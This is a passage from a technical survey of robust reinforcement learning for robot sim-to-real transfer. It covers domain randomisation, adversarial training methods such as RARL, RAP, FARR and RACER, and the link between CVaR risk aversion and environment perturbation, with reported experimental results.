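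The ranking may not hold for other systems. Irrelevant objects made little difference here, but they were essential for Tobin and colleagues' detector, which had to pick out one geometric shape among several.

Jin and colleagues also compared episode-level randomisation, which draws a value once and holds it until the episode ends, with frame-level randomisation, which draws a new value at every simulation step. Averaged over the five tasks, frame-level changes raised real-world success by 5.9 percentage points for camera position, 5.6 for background and 0.8 for lighting. The researchers argue that constant change stops the model from fixating on a static scene. The model may also benefit from seeing more variations. With 100 demonstrations per task, it sees at most 100 camera positions under episode-level randomisation and many more under frame-level randomisation.

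Table height and irrelevant objects were kept fixed within each episode because changing them midway would disrupt the task. Friction and mass should also stay fixed within an episode if the policy is meant to infer them. If friction changed at random at every step, what the policy learned about friction from one push would not help it predict the result of the next.

In a final experiment, Jin and colleagues added reinforcement learning in the simulator. They started from a modified model that had learned from unvaried demonstrations and succeeded in 5.6% of real trials on average. Reinforcement learning raised this to 33.4% without randomisation and 42.8% with it. Randomisation thus added 9.4 percentage points, compared with 27.8 from reinforcement learning alone.

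### How wide should the ranges be?

Jin and colleagues describe the aim of randomisation as covering real conditions rather than matching them. Wider ranges can cover more conditions, but ranges that are too wide can hurt training. A policy that has to work on every level may become overcautious, as it can when an uncertainty set is too broad. If the levels differ too much, the policy may not learn the task at all.

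Xu and Tran ran into these difficulties with a motorised cart that had to swing a hanging pendulum upright. Their first controller, trained without randomisation, reversed the real cart's motor voltage so violently that a plastic wheel broke within two seconds. They then smoothed the voltage and tried three randomisation schemes. One varied every physical parameter by up to 10%, another varied four parameters by up to 10%, and the third varied three motor parameters by up to 5%. Only a controller from the third scheme worked on the real cart.

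Xu and Tran describe this as evidence from a limited set of experiments. The successful scheme randomised fewer parameters, and over a narrower range, than the others, so we cannot tell from the comparison which difference mattered. They had also modelled their equipment closely, which left a smaller gap between simulation and reality for randomisation to cover.

Their simulated tests show more directly that a wide range of variation can prevent learning. When all four parameters varied by up to 10% from the first episode, the controller never brought the pendulum upright in 300 tests. When the limit instead grew steadily from 0 to 10% over the first 500 episodes, the controller succeeded in every test with little or moderate noise and in 88 of 100 with severe noise.

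### Ranges that follow the agent

A timetable like Xu and Tran's widens the parameter ranges regardless of how well the agent is doing. Automatic domain randomisation can start training in a single level, and it widens a parameter's range once the agent does well near the edge of that range. The designer no longer has to guess how much variety the agent can handle at each stage.

Under uniform sampling, the agent spends much of its time in levels it has already mastered. Active Domain Randomization instead searches for the simulator settings that are most informative or difficult for the current policy and concentrates training on them, according to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026).

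Both methods can work from the simulator alone. They can find levels that suit the agent's ability, but without measurements from the real robot they cannot identify which levels resemble it. An agent may learn to handle a wide range of friction values and still fail on the robot because the simulator omits a delay.

### Fitting the ranges to real data

Other methods use real measurements to choose the distribution. SimOpt, the method of *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), alternates between simulator and robot. According to *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020), each round shifts the distribution of simulator parameters to bring the policy's simulated behaviour closer to its behaviour on the real robot. But the robot has to run unfinished policies, which may be unsafe.

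Offline domain randomisation avoids those runs by using data that someone has already recorded. The data consist of transitions, each giving a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a version that chooses the distribution under which the recorded transitions are most likely:

max over φ of Σ log E[P(s′ | s, a, θ)], with θ drawn from p_φ

The sum runs over the recorded transitions, and φ is the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution over simulator parameters. A policy then trains on levels drawn from the fitted distribution. Fickinger and colleagues report that in earlier experiments DROPO, a method of this type, transferred better than uniform randomisation on standard benchmarks.

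They prove that, as the number of independently recorded transitions grows, the fitted distribution converges on the true parameters θ*. The main conditions are these:

- Some setting θ* of the simulator reproduces the real system exactly.
- The parameters lie within known bounds, and the simulator's transition probabilities change continuously with them.
- Every recorded transition has at least a certain minimum probability under every distribution that the method considers.
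- Only a distribution concentrated entirely on θ* reproduces the real transition probabilities.

This convergence is in probability, meaning that a large error becomes less and less likely. If there is also a limit on how sharply the likelihood can change, convergence occurs with probability one.

As the amount of data grows without limit, the fitted distribution narrows to a single point, so the theorem supports measuring accurately more than training on varied environments. When data is limited, the distribution keeps some width, which reflects the uncertainty that remains after measurement. If the simulator leaves out an important effect, the first condition fails and the theorem does not apply.

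### Should a designer measure or randomise?

Time on a real robot is scarce, so a designer has to decide how much of it to use for measurement. Rizvi and Tomar (2026) studied this choice with a simulated pendulum in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*. A second simulator stood in for the real machine. Its mass of 2.0 and length of 1.5 were hidden from the designer, whose initial guess was 1.0 for both. Rizvi and Tomar trained 250 policies, varying the number of measurement runs from 0 to 50 and the width of the randomisation from 0 to 50% on either side of the current estimate.

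Returns in this task are negative, and values closer to zero are better. Without measurement, the average return was between −717 and −771 at every randomisation width. With no randomisation, five measurement runs raised the average to about −420, and ten raised it to −344. Further runs barely improved it. Once the designer had any measurements, the best width was zero, and the widest setting lowered the return by 165 to 198 points.

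The ranges centred on a bad guess never included the true values, so Rizvi and Tomar also drew mass and length from between 0.3 and 3.0, which did include them. Without measurement, this policy averaged −749, about the same as the others, so including the true values was not enough. The researchers conclude that a policy trained for the whole range was mediocre on any particular pendulum. They do not report giving the policy a memory, so we don't know how well an adaptive policy would have done. They also acknowledge that the widest ranges may have needed longer training.

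The setting favoured measurement because only two parameters were unknown and both simulators used the same equations, so a good estimate could remove nearly all of the mismatch. With half the sensor noise, about five measurement runs were enough, while with double the noise it took nearly fifty. Wide randomisation did help when the initial guess was further from the truth and no measurements were available.

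Rizvi and Tomar recommend measuring whatever can be measured and randomising what remains uncertain. They expect broad randomisation to be more useful when the simulator omits effects such as backlash, delay or complicated contact, because no choice of mass and length can make up for a missing effect. The puck experiment was closer to that situation. Peng and colleagues did little calibration, and the simulated and real arms moved along noticeably different paths under identical commands. Their policy with memory still succeeded in 89% of real trials, though they thought more careful calibration would probably have improved the result.

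## What does an adversary in the training loop add?

Domain randomisation varies only what the designer thought to list, and it finds hard cases by chance. If a walking robot falls only when something shoves its left foot mid-stride, random variation may seldom produce that shove. Adversarial reinforcement learning trains an adversary to find such cases while the agent learns to handle them.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

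In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treated errors in a simulator as extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a force at the points of contact that opposes the robot's motion. They reasoned that a policy able to withstand disturbing forces should also cope with unfamiliar masses and floors, so the designer would not have to list every parameter that might be wrong. The idea comes from H∞ control, in which engineers design controllers for the worst disturbance.

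In their method, RARL, the agent and the adversary both observe the state at each time step and then act at the same moment. The agent moves its joints, while the adversary applies forces to chosen points on the agent's body. If the agent receives reward r, the adversary receives −r, which makes the game zero-sum. The objective is

max over μ of [min over ν of R(μ, ν)]

where μ is the agent's policy, ν is the adversary's policy and R is the agent's expected return. This is the maximin rule, with the adversary's policies in place of levels.

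Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Both policies start with random settings.
2. The adversary's policy stays fixed while the agent plays batches of episodes against it and updates its own policy to raise its return.
3. The agent's policy stays fixed while the adversary plays batches of episodes and learns to lower the agent's return.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.

The adversary has to keep learning because the agent could otherwise exploit patterns in its behaviour. The designer sets the difficulty by limiting the force the adversary can apply. If the limit is zero, RARL reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. If it is very high, the agent cannot do the task at all and learning becomes unstable.

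The learned attacks can be subtle. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary pushes a leaning pole further over if the cart is standing still. If the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart has to go faster to stay under it. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on the pole and on four simulated bodies that had to move forward: a half-cheetah with two legs, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. For each task, they compared 50 training runs of RARL with runs of the same learning algorithm without an adversary.

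To test the worst case, the researchers froze each trained policy and trained an adversary against it. The RARL policies performed better. All the policies had trained with one mass and one friction value, so the researchers also tested them in new conditions by changing the mass in four tasks and the friction in three. They left the swimmer out of both tests because these changes hardly affect it, and the pole out of the friction test because friction plays no part in that task. The RARL policies received more reward than the others as conditions moved away from those of training. When mass and friction changed together, the RARL policies received more reward in most combinations for the hopper and the half-cheetah.

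RARL optimises for the worst case, but its inventors also proposed it as a way to improve generalisation. The maximin objective does not guarantee better generalisation, because a push on the hopper's foot cannot reproduce every effect of a heavier torso.

RARL did little or no harm to performance when tested without disturbances. Its average return over the 50 runs was higher than that of ordinary training in the four movement tasks, and both methods solved the pole task. The best RARL policy scored higher than the best ordinary one for the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and the walker (5,854 against 5,418), and slightly lower for the swimmer and the hopper. The ordinary policies had trained with no disturbances, so the comparison doesn't show that an adversary that learns is better than random pushes or domain randomisation.

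### Attacks on actions and observations

An adversary can also act through the agent's own motors. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020), the adversary adds a command b to the agent's command a, so the robot carries out a + b. The agent's commands range from −1 to 1 and the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25. The researchers limit each command separately, because a limit on the sum would let the agent cancel the attack by always demanding full power. This kind of adversary is easy to set up, since the designer does not have to choose where on the body it pushes. It can imitate a weak or unreliable motor, but there are many changes in physics it cannot imitate, such as a large change in the mass of a joint.

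An adversary that acts on observations looks for a small change to the input that causes a large change in the agent's decision. Schott and colleagues express this as a search for an altered input x′ that maximises L(f(x), f(x′)) while staying within a distance ε of the true input x, where f is the neural network and L measures how much its output changes. The simplest method, FGSM, calculates how a small change to each number in the input would affect the network's error, then shifts the whole input one step in the most harmful direction. This requires access to the network's weights, which a designer has during training. Researchers first developed such attacks for image classifiers and by 2017 had shown that they also work on reinforcement-learning agents. In adversarial training, the agent practises on the falsified observations while the true state and the reward stay the same. A policy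 with memory has some protection, because one false image matters less when the decision depends on a sequence of images. The training is relevant to faulty sensors and deliberate tampering, but it gives the agent no practice with physical changes to the environment, such as a slippery floor.

### Overfitting to a single opponent

An agent may learn to beat one adversary instead of learning to withstand disturbances in general. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot can lean north at every step. Once the wind stops, it keeps leaning and may fall over.

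Alternating updates may not fix this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaning into the wind earns a reward of 1, leaning the wrong way earns 0, and walking carefully earns 0.8 whichever way the wind blows. Walking carefully is the maximin choice, but the agent does better by leaning north when the wind is from the north. The adversary then switches to a south wind, the agent switches to leaning south, and the two can continue like this indefinitely without the agent ever having a reason to walk carefully.

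Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train the agent against several adversaries, a method they call RAP. Each adversary starts with different random settings. The program picks one at random for each episode, and each adversary learns only from the episodes it takes part in. If half the adversaries blow from the north and half from the south, leaning in either direction earns 0.5 on average and careful walking earns 0.8.

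To check for overfitting, the researchers swapped adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random starting points. Agents trained with one adversary earned high returns against that adversary but very low returns against adversaries from other runs. Agents trained with three adversaries did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs. This is only a partial test of the worst case, because the swapped adversaries had learned to defeat other agents.

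The researchers also tested a hopper, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant in new conditions. In each of eight held-out tests, some body parts (and sometimes the floor) had the highest friction in a set range, and the rest had the lowest. The table gives the mean return over the eight tests and the return in the worst of them, both averaged over ten training runs.

| Robot | Measure | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
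|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Mean | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Hopper | Worst test | 410 | 490 | 600 | 580 | 1,560 |
| Half-cheetah | Mean | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Half-cheetah | Worst test | 4,400 | 5,110 | 4,960 | 5,560 | 2,800 |
| Ant | Mean | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |
| Ant | Worst test | 130 | 420 | 210 | 160 | 700 |

Several adversaries were clearly better than one for the hopper, somewhat better for the half-cheetah and about the same for the ant. Domain randomisation had the highest mean return for the hopper and the ant. Its mean for the hopper was almost the same as that of three adversaries, but its return in the worst test was more than twice as high. Training with adversaries prepared the agent for the worst disturbance of its actions, but prepared it poorly for some unfamiliar friction settings.

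On the half-cheetah, domain randomisation did worse than training without any perturbation, even when the researchers tested it on the same ranges of mass and friction that it had trained on (3,864 against 5,659). The policy did much better at low friction than elsewhere, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that training favoured low friction at the expense of the other settings because the objective rewards only the average. Training must also have failed to find the best policy, since a policy that maximised the average over those ranges would have scored at least as well there as the unperturbed one. The researchers also attribute the result partly to optimisation. When they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

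They present this as an advantage of adversaries, which don't require the designer to choose a good friction range. But the designer still has to choose the adversary's strength, and the number of adversaries also matters. For the hopper, results improved with up to three adversaries and then tended to decline, perhaps because each one had fewer episodes to learn from. The averages over changed conditions also don't show how much performance each method lost in the unmodified simulator.

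Averaging over all the adversaries can hide a weakness too. If nine out of ten blow from the north, leaning north earns 0.9 on average and beats careful walking, even though it fails completely against the tenth. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes maximising the average return against the k adversaries that hurt the agent most. With k = 2, leaning north earns an average of only 0.5, so careful walking wins. The objective is the worst case within the group when k = 1, and the same as RAP's when k is the size of the group. In each round, the method ranks the adversaries, updates only the worst k, ranks them again and trains the agent against the new worst k.

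Dong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using a group of adversaries. Suppose a randomly drawn adversary has probability q of being almost as harmful as the worst possible one. The probability that none of m independent draws is that harmful is (1 − q)ᵐ. If q were 5%, 59 draws would include a near-worst adversary with a probability of just over 95%. For an adversary controlled by a neural network, q is unknown and could be tiny, so in practice the researchers train the adversaries.

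### Keeping the task possible

An unrestricted adversary can make the task impossible and so teach the agent to give up, as with the household robot and the locked cabinet. Restricting the adversary by hand works when the only thing to set is a limit on force, but becomes difficult when the adversary controls a whole building's layout.

Feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning (FARR), the method that Lanier and colleagues propose, sets a threshold on the return instead. A level is feasible if some policy can earn at least λ there. The adversary may still choose any level, but it pays a penalty for an infeasible one. In the notation used earlier for returns, the agent's score becomes

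U_λ(π, θ) = C if [max over π′ of U(π′, θ)] < λ, and U(π, θ) otherwise

where C is larger than any return the agent could earn. The adversary wants this score to be low, so any feasible level suits it better than an infeasible one. Lanier and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this game, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, is also an equilibrium of the game with only the feasible levels. In the earlier example with four levels, any λ above 1 and no higher than 7 excludes just the nearly hopeless level, and maximin then selects policy C.

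The designer doesn't need to know in advance which levels are feasible, because FARR trains a separate policy on each candidate level and checks whether its return reaches λ. The agent and the adversary each build a collection of strategies. In every round, FARR calculates the best random mixture of each side's strategies, trains a new agent policy against the adversary's mixture, and adds randomly chosen levels to the adversary's collection.

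The researchers tested FARR in Lava World, a five-by-five grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary hides a goal in any cell except the agent's starting cell. The agent loses 1 point per step until it finds the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. With λ = −10, the feasible levels are exactly those where the goal lies outside the lava.

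An ordinary maximin adversary always put the goal in the lava. The agent responded by jumping straight in, which lost 15 points instead of the 20 it would lose in a hopeless search. Domain randomisation produced the same behaviour because most cells are lava. Training on regret gave a better mixture of goals, but FARR had the highest worst-case return over feasible goals.

In a second set of tests, the adversary controlled the distribution of horizontal forces on the torso of a half-cheetah, a hopper or a walker. Lanier and colleagues tried three values of the threshold λ for each robot. FARR produced strong worst-case returns over the feasible forces in every case, while the plain maximin agents consistently failed to learn. Domain randomisation and regret gave robust policies only in some cases, such as the hopper with the highest threshold.

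These experiments measured the worst case within a known range of levels and did not test conditions outside it. The main results are lowest returns, which don't show how FARR affects performance in ordinary conditions. FARR also needs a lot of compute because it trains a separate policy for every candidate level, and Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that random search for levels is a limitation. The designer still has to choose λ, ideally based on what the task requires. If it is too high, the agent will not train on difficult conditions that it may meet after deployment.

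Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, restrain the adversary within an episode. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary a reward of

−(r + R(s))

where R(s) grows as the agent approaches failure, for example when a walker's torso drops below a set height. The adversary therefore loses reward by keeping the agent close to a fall. On a running task, agents learned better when the adversary eased off in risky states than when it attacked harder there or ignored the risk. RACER also changes how the agent learns. The underlying algorithm uses two networks to estimate the value of each action and relies on the lower estimate. Under attack the two can disagree widely, which makes the lower one too pessimistic, so RACER penalises large disagreements.

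### Testing with a fresh adversary

An agent's return during adversarial training is a poor measure of its robustness, because a high return may only mean that the adversary is weak. A better test is to freeze the policy and train a fresh adversary against it. Because the agent can no longer adapt, the adversary can focus on its remaining weaknesses. The resulting return is still only an upper limit on the worst-case return, since a better adversary might reduce it further.

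Dong and colleagues ran this test on a hopper, a half-cheetah and a walker. Their adversaries applied forces to chosen points on the body, as in RARL. The table gives normalised returns.

| Robot | Test | No adversary in training | RARL | RAP | Worst-k training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Hopper | Fresh adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
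| Half-cheetah | Undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Half-cheetah | Fresh adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker | Undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker | Fresh adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Worst-k training gave the highest return against a fresh adversary on all three robots and barely lowered the return when nothing disturbed the agent. RAP cut the walker's undisturbed return by about half and did not improve its return against the fresh adversary. Some of the averages are uncertain. For example, the walker's undisturbed return under worst-k training was 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.44. When tested with new masses and friction, worst-k training clearly improved results for the hopper and the half-cheetah and was competitive for the walker.

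These results also weaken the case for training against a single adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues had suspected that RARL succeeded in its original tests because its inventors chose the points of attack carefully. Dong and colleagues used the same kind of attack, yet on the half-cheetah and the walker, agents trained with RARL did about as badly against a new adversary as agents trained without any adversary.

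Wu and colleagues built RACER on QARL, which makes the adversary gradually more rational during training. They compared RACER with QARL, RARL and other adversarial methods on four tasks. They froze each policy, trained an adversary against it and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations.

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
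| Hopper, standing | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah, running | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Pole on a cart | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER had the highest mean in every task, but the evidence is weak because each method had only five runs. Its lead over the better of the other two methods is less than 1.5 standard errors in each task. The pole task barely distinguishes the three methods because they all score close to the maximum of 500. Wu and colleagues also tested without an adversary, changing properties such as mass and friction to create new conditions, and report that RACER had the best average in all four tasks.

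It is harder to tell how much RACER lowered returns in ordinary conditions, because Wu and colleagues report results against trained adversaries without giving the same policies' undisturbed returns. They do list returns for policies trained and run without an adversary: 261 for the walker, 119 for the hopper, 275 for the cheetah and 498.5 for the pole. RARL policies under attack scored about as well as these on every task except the hopper, where they scored higher. Either RARL made the policies very robust or the attacks did little damage. Part of the reason may be that Wu and colleagues capped the adversary's force in sensitive tasks to keep the agent from collapsing completely.

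## Why does aversion to risk amount to perturbing the environment?

An adversary makes training harder by changing what happens to the agent, whereas risk-averse learning gives bad outcomes more weight without changing the simulator. For CVaR and many other measures of risk, risk-averse learning is mathematically the same as maximising average return in an environment that an adversary has made less favourable, within a fixed limit.

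### Value at risk and CVaR

Let Z be the return of an episode, which varies by chance. The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the return that marks the upper edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, define it as the smallest return z such that the probability of getting z or less is at least α:

VaR_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α}

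In the earlier example, policy A's four equally likely returns were 10, 10, 2 and 0. The probability of a return of 0 or less is 0.25, and the probability of 2 or less is 0.5, so the VaR at α = 0.5 is 2. It would still be 2 if the lowest return were −1,000 instead of 0, so VaR is a poor measure of how bad the worst outcomes are.

CVaR averages all the returns in the worst fraction:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR_β(Z) dβ, with β running from 0 to α

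In the example, VaR_β is 0 for β up to 0.25 and 2 for β between 0.25 and 0.5, so the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 1. If the lowest return were −1,000 instead of 0, the CVaR would be −499.

Sometimes the worst fraction includes only part of an outcome's probability. At α = 0.4, it includes the full 0.25 for the return of 0 but only 0.15 for the return of 2, so CVaR is 0.15 × 2 / 0.4 = 0.75.

### CVaR as the mean in a worse environment

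CVaR has a second definition, its dual form:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here ξ assigns each outcome a number that multiplies its probability. The condition E[ξ] = 1 ensures that the new probabilities add up to 1. CVaR at α is thus the lowest mean obtainable by reweighting the outcomes without multiplying any probability by more than 1/α.

To make the mean as low as possible within this limit, we raise the probability of the lowest return as far as the limit allows, then that of the next lowest, and so on until the new probabilities add up to 1. Each new probability is 1/α times its original value, so the chosen outcomes had a total original probability of α. All other outcomes now have probability zero, so the new mean is the average over the worst fraction α, and the two definitions agree.

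At α = 0.5, each probability can at most double. Raising the probabilities of the returns 0 and 2 from 0.25 to 0.5 each leaves zero probability for the two returns of 10, and the mean is 1, as before. Any other permitted reweighting gives a higher mean. For example, probabilities of 0.5 for 0, 0.3 for 2 and 0.2 for 10 give 2.6.

CVaR's guarantee about deployment comes from its dual form. In the example, the agent will earn at least 1 on average under every deployment distribution that at most doubles the probability of each outcome. But an outcome that is impossible in training has probability zero, which doubling does not change, so the guarantee does not cover conditions that the simulator cannot produce.

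Godbout and Durand describe 1/α as a perturbation budget, which allows no change at α = 1 and grows without limit as α approaches 0.

### A budget for the whole episode

An episode consists of many transitions, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) used this in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* to connect CVaR with errors in a simulator's transition probabilities. They work with costs, so their signs are the reverse of those used here.

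In their setting, an adversary multiplies the probability of the transition at each step t by a factor δ_t. The probabilities of leaving any state must still add up to 1, and along every possible path through the episode the factors must satisfy

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η

where T is the number of steps and η is the adversary's budget. Their Proposition 1 states that the lowest expected return the adversary can cause is exactly the CVaR at α = 1/η. A policy with a high CVaR in the original environment therefore has a high expected return in every environment that the adversary could create within its budget.

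Suppose the agent in the maze walks through two corridors. In each one, a draught has a 0.25 probability of blowing it off course, in which case it loses a point. Its expected loss is therefore 0.5 points. An adversary with a budget of 4 can make the draught certain in the first corridor, but then has nothing left for the second. The expected loss rises to 1.25 points. CVaR at α = 0.25, the agent's average loss over the worst quarter of the original episodes, is also 1.25 points.

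A learning algorithm can instead apply CVaR afresh at every step. At α = 0.25, this lets the adversary quadruple the probability of a draught in each corridor. An episode with two draughts becomes 16 times as likely, rising in probability from 1/16 to 1, so the agent is certain to lose 2 points. Over ten steps at α = 0.5, the adversary could make an episode up to 1,024 times as likely.

Risk aversion at every step is equivalent to a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, where Nature chooses the transition probabilities for each state and action independently. With CVaR, the set 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution that makes no next state more than 1/α times as likely as it was under the original transition probabilities. Chow and colleagues credit the general equivalence to an earlier paper by Osogami. They call risk aversion at every step very conservative because the worst can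 happen at each one.

### Can one policy suit every level of risk?

CVaR over the whole episode is harder to optimise than CVaR at every step, because the right level of caution may depend on what has already happened. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that adds a running risk level y to the state. The algorithm sets y to α at the start and multiplies it at each transition by the adversary's factor for that transition. This approach was appealing because a single policy, choosing actions from the state and y, would be optimal for every initial α.

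In 2023, Hau and colleagues published a small decision problem for which the algorithm returns a suboptimal policy, a failure that Godbout and Durand explain. The agent reaches, with equal probability, either state s₁, where it chooses among three actions, or state s₂, where it has no choice. With α = 0.5, the algorithm's policy takes the second action in s₁ if y is at most 0.5 and the first action otherwise.

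In actual play, y stays at 0.5 and the agent takes the second action. The worst half of its episodes are those that pass through s₁, so the true CVaR doubles their probability. But in the algorithm, doubling that probability would raise y to 1 and switch the policy to the first action. The algorithm therefore never evaluates the second action under that action's worst case, and it overestimates the policy's CVaR. Godbout and Durand prove that such an error can only be an overestimate.

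They also prove that, in the same problem, no policy of this form is optimal for every α. The best choice in s₁ is the second action for α = 0.25, the third for α = 0.5 and the first for α = 0.75. The agent reaches s₁ with y = 0.5 in all three cases, so a rule that depends only on the state and y must treat them the same way. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters. Their result concerns this way of breaking CVaR into steps; the dual form still holds, and their proofs rely on it.

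### Risk within a level and across levels

An agent faces risk within a level when the same policy can get different returns there, for example because a draught sometimes blows. It faces risk across levels when the designer does not know which level the agent will meet. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) notes that risk-sensitive methods usually address chance within a single environment. Its method instead addresses uncertainty about which environment the agent will face.

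Suppose one policy returns 0 or 10 with equal probability in every level, while a second always returns 10 in half of the levels and always returns 0 in the other half. If the designer pools all the episodes, both policies have a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5, because each returns 0 half the time. If the designer instead ranks levels by expected return, the first policy has a CVaR of 5, because it averages 5 in every level, while the second still has a CVaR of 0. Only the second policy's average return would fall if deployment contained a larger share of the levels where it returns 0.

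What the learner in effect perturbs depends on the kind of risk it avoids. Aversion to risk within a level in effect makes unlucky transitions more likely, as in a windier maze, while aversion to risk across levels makes difficult levels more common. If a simulator has no randomness, a deterministic policy gets the same return every time it plays a level, so aversion to risk within the level changes nothing, however inaccurate the simulator is.

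### Learning from the worst simulators

*EPOpt* is an early method for risk across levels. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, tested it on a simulated hopper and half-cheetah. They drew the torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia from bell-shaped distributions with upper and lower limits. Each training iteration works as follows:

1. The program draws 240 simulators from the distribution.
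2. The current policy plays one episode in each.
3. The program ranks the episodes by return and keeps the worst fraction ε.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm updates the policy using only those episodes.

The fraction ε corresponds to α. With ε = 1, the program keeps every episode and the method is ordinary domain randomisation. The stated objective is the average return over the worst fraction of simulators. But the program ranks each simulator by only one episode, so a low return could come from a difficult simulator or from an unlucky start in an easy one. In practice, the method therefore responds to both kinds of risk.

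Learning was unstable when ε was small from the start. The underlying algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to high returns and less likely if they led to low ones. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that an agent which learns only from poor episodes mostly learns what to avoid, and may not explore enough to find anything better. They therefore trained with ε = 1 at first and lowered it later.

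In one test, the hopper's torso mass ranged from 3 to 9. Policies trained on a single mass became unstable when the mass differed even slightly. A policy trained on a distribution of masses with ε = 0.1 did well across the whole range. In another test, the torso mass was fixed at 6 during training and only the other three parameters varied. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when the mass had varied too. The reweighting argument cannot explain this result, because no reweighting of simulators with a mass of 6 produces one with a mass of 8.

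The researchers also trained policies with different values of ε, using ε = 1 for the first 100 iterations and the chosen value for the next 100. They tested each policy on a grid of physical settings. The table gives the mean, standard deviation, and 5th, 10th and 25th percentiles of the returns.

| Training | Mean | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
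| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 646 |
| ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 |

Randomisation alone accounted for all of the improvement in the mean, and risk aversion then lowered the mean slightly. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the return at the 10th percentile. With mild risk aversion (ε = 0.5), the 5th and 10th percentiles were lower than at ε = 1. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.05 lowered the mean further and improved only the 5th percentile, by less than 3%.

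*EPOpt* can also update its distribution of simulators as data arrive from the target environment. Rajeswaran and colleagues tried this with a simulated target that was very unlikely under the initial distribution. The hopper needed five episodes in the target to learn to move without falling and eleven to perform well. Rajeswaran and colleagues estimate that the ordinary algorithm, starting from scratch in the target, would need more than 20,000 episodes.

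### Tests of risk aversion within one environment

Several later methods train an agent in a single environment to avoid the risk that comes from its randomness, then test whether this caution also helps when conditions change. *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Zhang and Chen, 2020) uses distributional reinforcement learning, in which a network estimates the whole distribution of future returns instead of only its mean. The network produces 51 sample returns for each state and action, and the policy learns to raise the average of the lowest ones.

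The experiments used three simulated walking or running robots and added random noise to their motor commands after training. On the first, a two-legged walker, every risk-averse policy outperformed the risk-neutral one at all noise levels. On the half-cheetah, the best policy had learned from the worst 90% of returns. On the third robot, another walker, the best policy had learned from the worst 50%, and the risk-neutral policy was the most sensitive to noise. The best degree of risk aversion therefore depended on the task. The tests covered imperfect motors but not changes in mass or friction.

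Clavier, Allassonnière and Le Pennec (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation*, did change the mass. Their method maximises

E[Z] − k × SD(Z)

where SD is the standard deviation of the return and k sets the strength of the penalty. This too is equivalent to a perturbation. Suppose an adversary may reweight the outcomes but has to stay within a certain chi-squared distance of the original distribution, a measure based on the squared changes in the weights. For small distances, the lowest mean it can achieve is the original mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Unlike CVaR, which gives the best outcomes no weight at all, this adversary lowers an outcome's weight steadily as its return rises.

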